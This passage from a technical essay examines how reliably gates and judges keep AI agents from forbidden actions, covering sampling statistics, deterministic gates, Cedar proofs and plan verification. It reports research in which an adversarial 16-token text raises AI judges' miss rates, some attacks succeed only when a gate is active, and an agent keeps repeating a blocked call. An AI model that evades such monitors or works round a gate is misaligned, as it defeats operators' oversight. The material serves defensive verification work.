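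A live model may act differently each time, so each run is a sample. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this on an airline benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. They ran an agent based on the older model GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 tasks, with the randomness setting at zero. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded all five times on only 8.0% of tasks.

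They then added four deterministic gates that read the reservation data before a change. Success rose to 42.0%, mostly because of the gate on cancellations. In an audit of 161 cancellations that this gate blocked, all were real violations. The gate always returned the same result in the same situation, but the agent's behaviour still varied from run to run, and on one task it kept repeating the blocked call and never finished.

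### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose each live run has the same probability p of a violation, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees none, the usual 95% standard rules out every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

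The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Taken purely as a sample, Microsoft's 0% violation rate on 72 cases with ASSERT is compatible with a true rate of one violation in 25 runs. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would take about three weeks if run one after another at a minute each.

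The formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson limit, which works for any number of failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI judges, proves that the limit falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. In 500 runs, one violation raises the limit from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

A low upper limit on the violation rate per run can still allow a large risk over time. Suppose a model chooses the deletions in the nightly job, and 500 trial runs have produced no violations. That result is compatible with a violation rate of 0.6% per night, which would give an 89% chance of at least one violation within a year.

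Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a protection has helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original model nor the trained one failed at this, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to tell them apart. They point to similar zeros in published safety evaluations, such as a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on its misgrading rate is about 0.11%.

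Their method, ALE, needs far fewer checked runs. It reverses the effect of the training and keeps going past the original model until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 checked runs, ALE could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. But it requires the exact output probabilities of both models, and it assumes that the trend continues outside the measured range. It estimates the rate of one specified failure, which is weaker than giving an upper limit.

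### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes that test runs are independent and resemble future runs. Reddy and colleagues' figures show that independence can fail. If every run had had the same independent 29.6% chance of success, only about 0.2% of tasks would have succeeded five times in a row. The actual share was 8.0%, because some tasks were much easier than others.

Violations can also cluster by scenario. Suppose 500 clean runs consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 50 times. If each scenario either always leads to a violation or never does, the repeats add no information. The tester then has only ten observations, and the upper limit on the share of scenarios that lead to a violation is 26%.

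Combining safeguards raises the same problem. Two judges that each miss 10% of violations will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the second adds no protection if it misses the same violations as the first. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, warns that safety layers built on the same language model may fail together, so developers can't just multiply their failure rates.

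An attacker also doesn't choose cases at random. Ray added one fixed 16-token text to what the judges read, while leaving the action unchanged. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray also derives a limit on the risk in such a case:

risk of a violation ≤ min(1, δ + H·η)

Here δ is the risk limit that the developers established without an attacker, H is the number of steps in a task, and η is the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause at any step. If η is 0.2, the limit with an attacker reaches 1 after five steps and no longer guarantees anything.

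A gate can change what the agent does next. Ray proves that two systems can behave identically without a gate but differently once a gate blocks something, because one then stops while the other tries a new violation. In an experiment on 389 tasks, a strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was on. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a team can't use recordings made without a gate to predict how a system will behave with one.

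Changing the model, the system prompt or a tool description also makes the old sample out of date. Clean runs with the previous model don't count towards the 30,000. This is another reason to use scripted denial tests, which don't involve a model and so stay valid when the model changes.

### Which gates can support the word "never"

Classifiers and instructions to a model can support only a claim about how often a denied action executes. Deterministic code can support the claim that it never executes, but only if the code has all the information the rule depends on.

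The theory begins with Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness in 1985. In 2000 he showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps can enforce only safety properties. Ray's theorem about gates that must leave permitted behaviour unchanged extends this result to agents, whose actions may be irreversible and can contain unlimited data, such as any file name or amount. With Good(P) as the set of all histories that don't yet violate a policy P, it reads:

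a deterministic gate can enforce P ⟺ P is a safety policy, and the gate's program can recognise Good(P)

The theorem also shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the history and refuses any proposed action that would take that history outside Good(P).

The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct facts, that it decides before the action takes effect, and that a refusal itself has no external effect. To enforce a daily cap on payments, the gate needs a trustworthy clock. To enforce the rule about `/scratch`, it needs the file's actual location at the moment of deletion. If a tool deletes a file without declaring the deletion, the gate's history is incomplete and the theorem no longer applies.

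Reddy and colleagues' experiment shows how much correct facts matter. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this request correctly in 16 out of 16 runs with the gates, which read the database, and in at most 1 out of 16 without them.

The same gates also show that deterministic code isn't enough. Reddy and colleagues designed the software to let a call through if a gate crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. But a gate meant to support the claim that a denied action never executes has to refuse when it can't decide. Deterministic code also repeats its mistakes. Another of their gates, which checked changes to baggage, was wrong in 40 of the 42 calls it blocked.

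Ray offers a statistical certificate for classifiers. To keep the risk over a task of H steps to at most δ, developers use example violations to set the classifier's threshold so that it misses at most δ/H of them at each step, with an allowance for sample size. The bound assumes that future violations resemble the examples.

This certificate can make a system much less useful. Ray calibrated 23 judges, and with a 5% limit on the miss rate, all of them had to block every request. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of permitted requests. The 5% result reflects the small sample more than the judges. Ray had only 35 violations and used half of them for calibration, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge.

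Ray also proves that if a policy language allows two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, no program can determine in advance, for every policy, whether it will ever forbid anything. Caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions don't need such counters. Designers can restrict the language to rules of this kind, for which a program can always make this check.

### What a proof adds

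Tests of a deterministic gate cover only the calls that somebody tried. A proof can cover all of them, but it's important to know which part of the guarantee it establishes. The guarantee follows from two claims:

1. If the policy denies action a at step i, the gate doesn't answer "allow" when it checks a at that step.
2. If the effect of a occurs at step i, the gate has checked a for that step and answered "allow".

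The guarantee that a denied action never executes follows from two claims: the gate never answers "allow" for a denied action, and no action takes effect unless the gate has answered "allow" for it. A proof about the decision function establishes only the first claim, so it remains correct even if a nightly job executes denied actions without calling the gate.

Cedar, a policy language developed at AWS, shows how much work it takes to establish the first claim. Its policies consist of `permit` and `forbid` rules. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe modeling the language in 1,673 lines of Lean. They proved, among other things, that a matching `forbid` rule always leads to a denial, that Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

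These proofs cover every policy and request in the model, but customers use a different program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct weren't yet good enough, so they use differential testing instead. Every day, a generator sends millions of policies and requests to both the model and the Rust program. The developers keep a reduced set of these inputs as regression tests in continuous integration.

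Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before use. Random testing found another 21, including eight found by testing the code that reads and formats policies. The code that reads policies has no model in Lean, so no proof covers it. If it misreads a `forbid` rule, Cedar will apply the misread rule even if the rest of its code is correct.

The exact wording of a theorem matters too. If a `forbid` rule contains a misspelt attribute, evaluating it can cause an error, and Cedar ignores the rule. If another rule permits the request, the request goes through. The theorem still holds because it only covers `forbid` rules that match. The validator can catch the misspelling, but only if somebody runs it on the policy.

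Proofs can also replace some regression tests of the policy. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the design of the Cedar policy language, describes how to translate policies into logic. After developers reorganise a set of rules, a solver can search for a request that the old and new versions treat differently. If it proves that none exists, the two versions agree on every request, whereas a stored table of decisions covers only the requests listed in it.

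### Proving a plan

An agent's policy often concerns a sequence of actions. An airline's agent, for example, may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't yet flown. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a plan with explicit branches before the agent acts. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every route through the plan obeys the policy. A separate monitor checks each call before it runs.

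On 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues added these parts one at a time. They also let the model assemble plans from smaller ones that Dafny had already verified.

| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4 mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verification added | 10 | 24 |
| Smaller verified plans added | 12 | 22 |
| Monitor added (full Soteria) | 0 | 0 |

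The proofs alone prevented few violations, because the agent could depart from its plan and Dafny couldn't verify every plan completely. The proofs did help agents finish their work. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

Across 207 tasks from three benchmarks, Soteria had no violations with any of four models. But He and colleagues counted violations with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so neither the monitor nor the count would reveal a wrong formula. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

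The airline's policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One of the remaining published formulas accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, and no other compensation formula checks this. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would therefore violate the written policy but satisfy all the formulas.

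The proofs also assume that every tool behaves as described. The monitor compares each tool's result with its description and stops the run if they differ, but only after the tool has acted, so it would not prevent a hidden deletion like the one in `validate_patch`.

### Turning failed proofs into tests

A failed proof can be useful even to a team that never completes one. Many provers search for a counterexample, an input for which the program breaks its specification, and the proof succeeds if they show that none exists. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) describes Proof2Test, which turns a counterexample into a test that developers can run.

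In one Proof2Test example, a function should return the largest number in a list. The prover reports only that the result "may be violated", so the programmer can't see what is wrong. Internally, the prover has found a list of 11,800 numbers for which the function fails. Proof2Test looks for smaller counterexamples until it reaches a list of two numbers, 0 and 1, for which the function returns 0. The programmer can now see that the loop stops one step too early. After the repair, this counterexample stays in the regression suite as a test.

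For the gate, developers would try to prove that the decision function denies every deletion outside `/scratch`. The faulty name comparison would make the proof fail, and the counterexample could be a file in `/scratch-archive`. The developers could use that counterexample as their narrow test before anyone lost a file.

Huang and colleagues tried Proof2Test on 20 programs in the language Eiffel, where it took less than half a second on average. Occasionally a generated test passed, usually because the program did what its author wanted but its specification was incomplete. The method can also start from a correct program. A tool inserts faults, much as in mutation testing, and collects a test from each proof that then fails. The method requires a precise specification in the code, and results on 20 programs don't show how well it works on large programs.

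### The dispute between proof and testing

Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but "never to show their absence". His argument is especially strong for a gate, because an attacker needs only one call that the tests missed. The gate's decision function is a good candidate for proof because it is small and its rules are exact. Cedar's developers can recheck all their proofs in about three minutes, so proofs, like tests, can run on every change.

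Those who favour testing reply that the function is rarely the whole problem. PraisonAI's developers wrote a sound check but left it out of one file. Amazon Quick enforced its denials in the interface but not on the server. Proving either check correct would not have prevented these failures. Huang and colleagues, who build provers themselves, add that a proof depends on a correct compiler and working hardware, and that some requirements are hard to state formally. A test of the installed system exercises all its parts together.

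The published cases don't show that most failures lie in this wiring. Several of the defects that Garware tested were in the checks themselves, which let through files outside the permitted directory. A proof attempt could have exposed these defects. The sources also don't support a general claim that formal methods make agents safe. Among their 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable and also preserved the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. They gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main findings.

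Of the two claims behind the guarantee, the first suits proof because it concerns one function and an unlimited number of inputs. The second concerns a limited number of paths, each with its own code, so it needs tests of the running system or a design that leaves the agent no route around the gate. If developers have proved the decision function correct, they no longer need to test 200 locations on every path. A few tests can show whether the nightly job calls the gate with the file it is going to delete, and whether it stops when the gate returns "deny".
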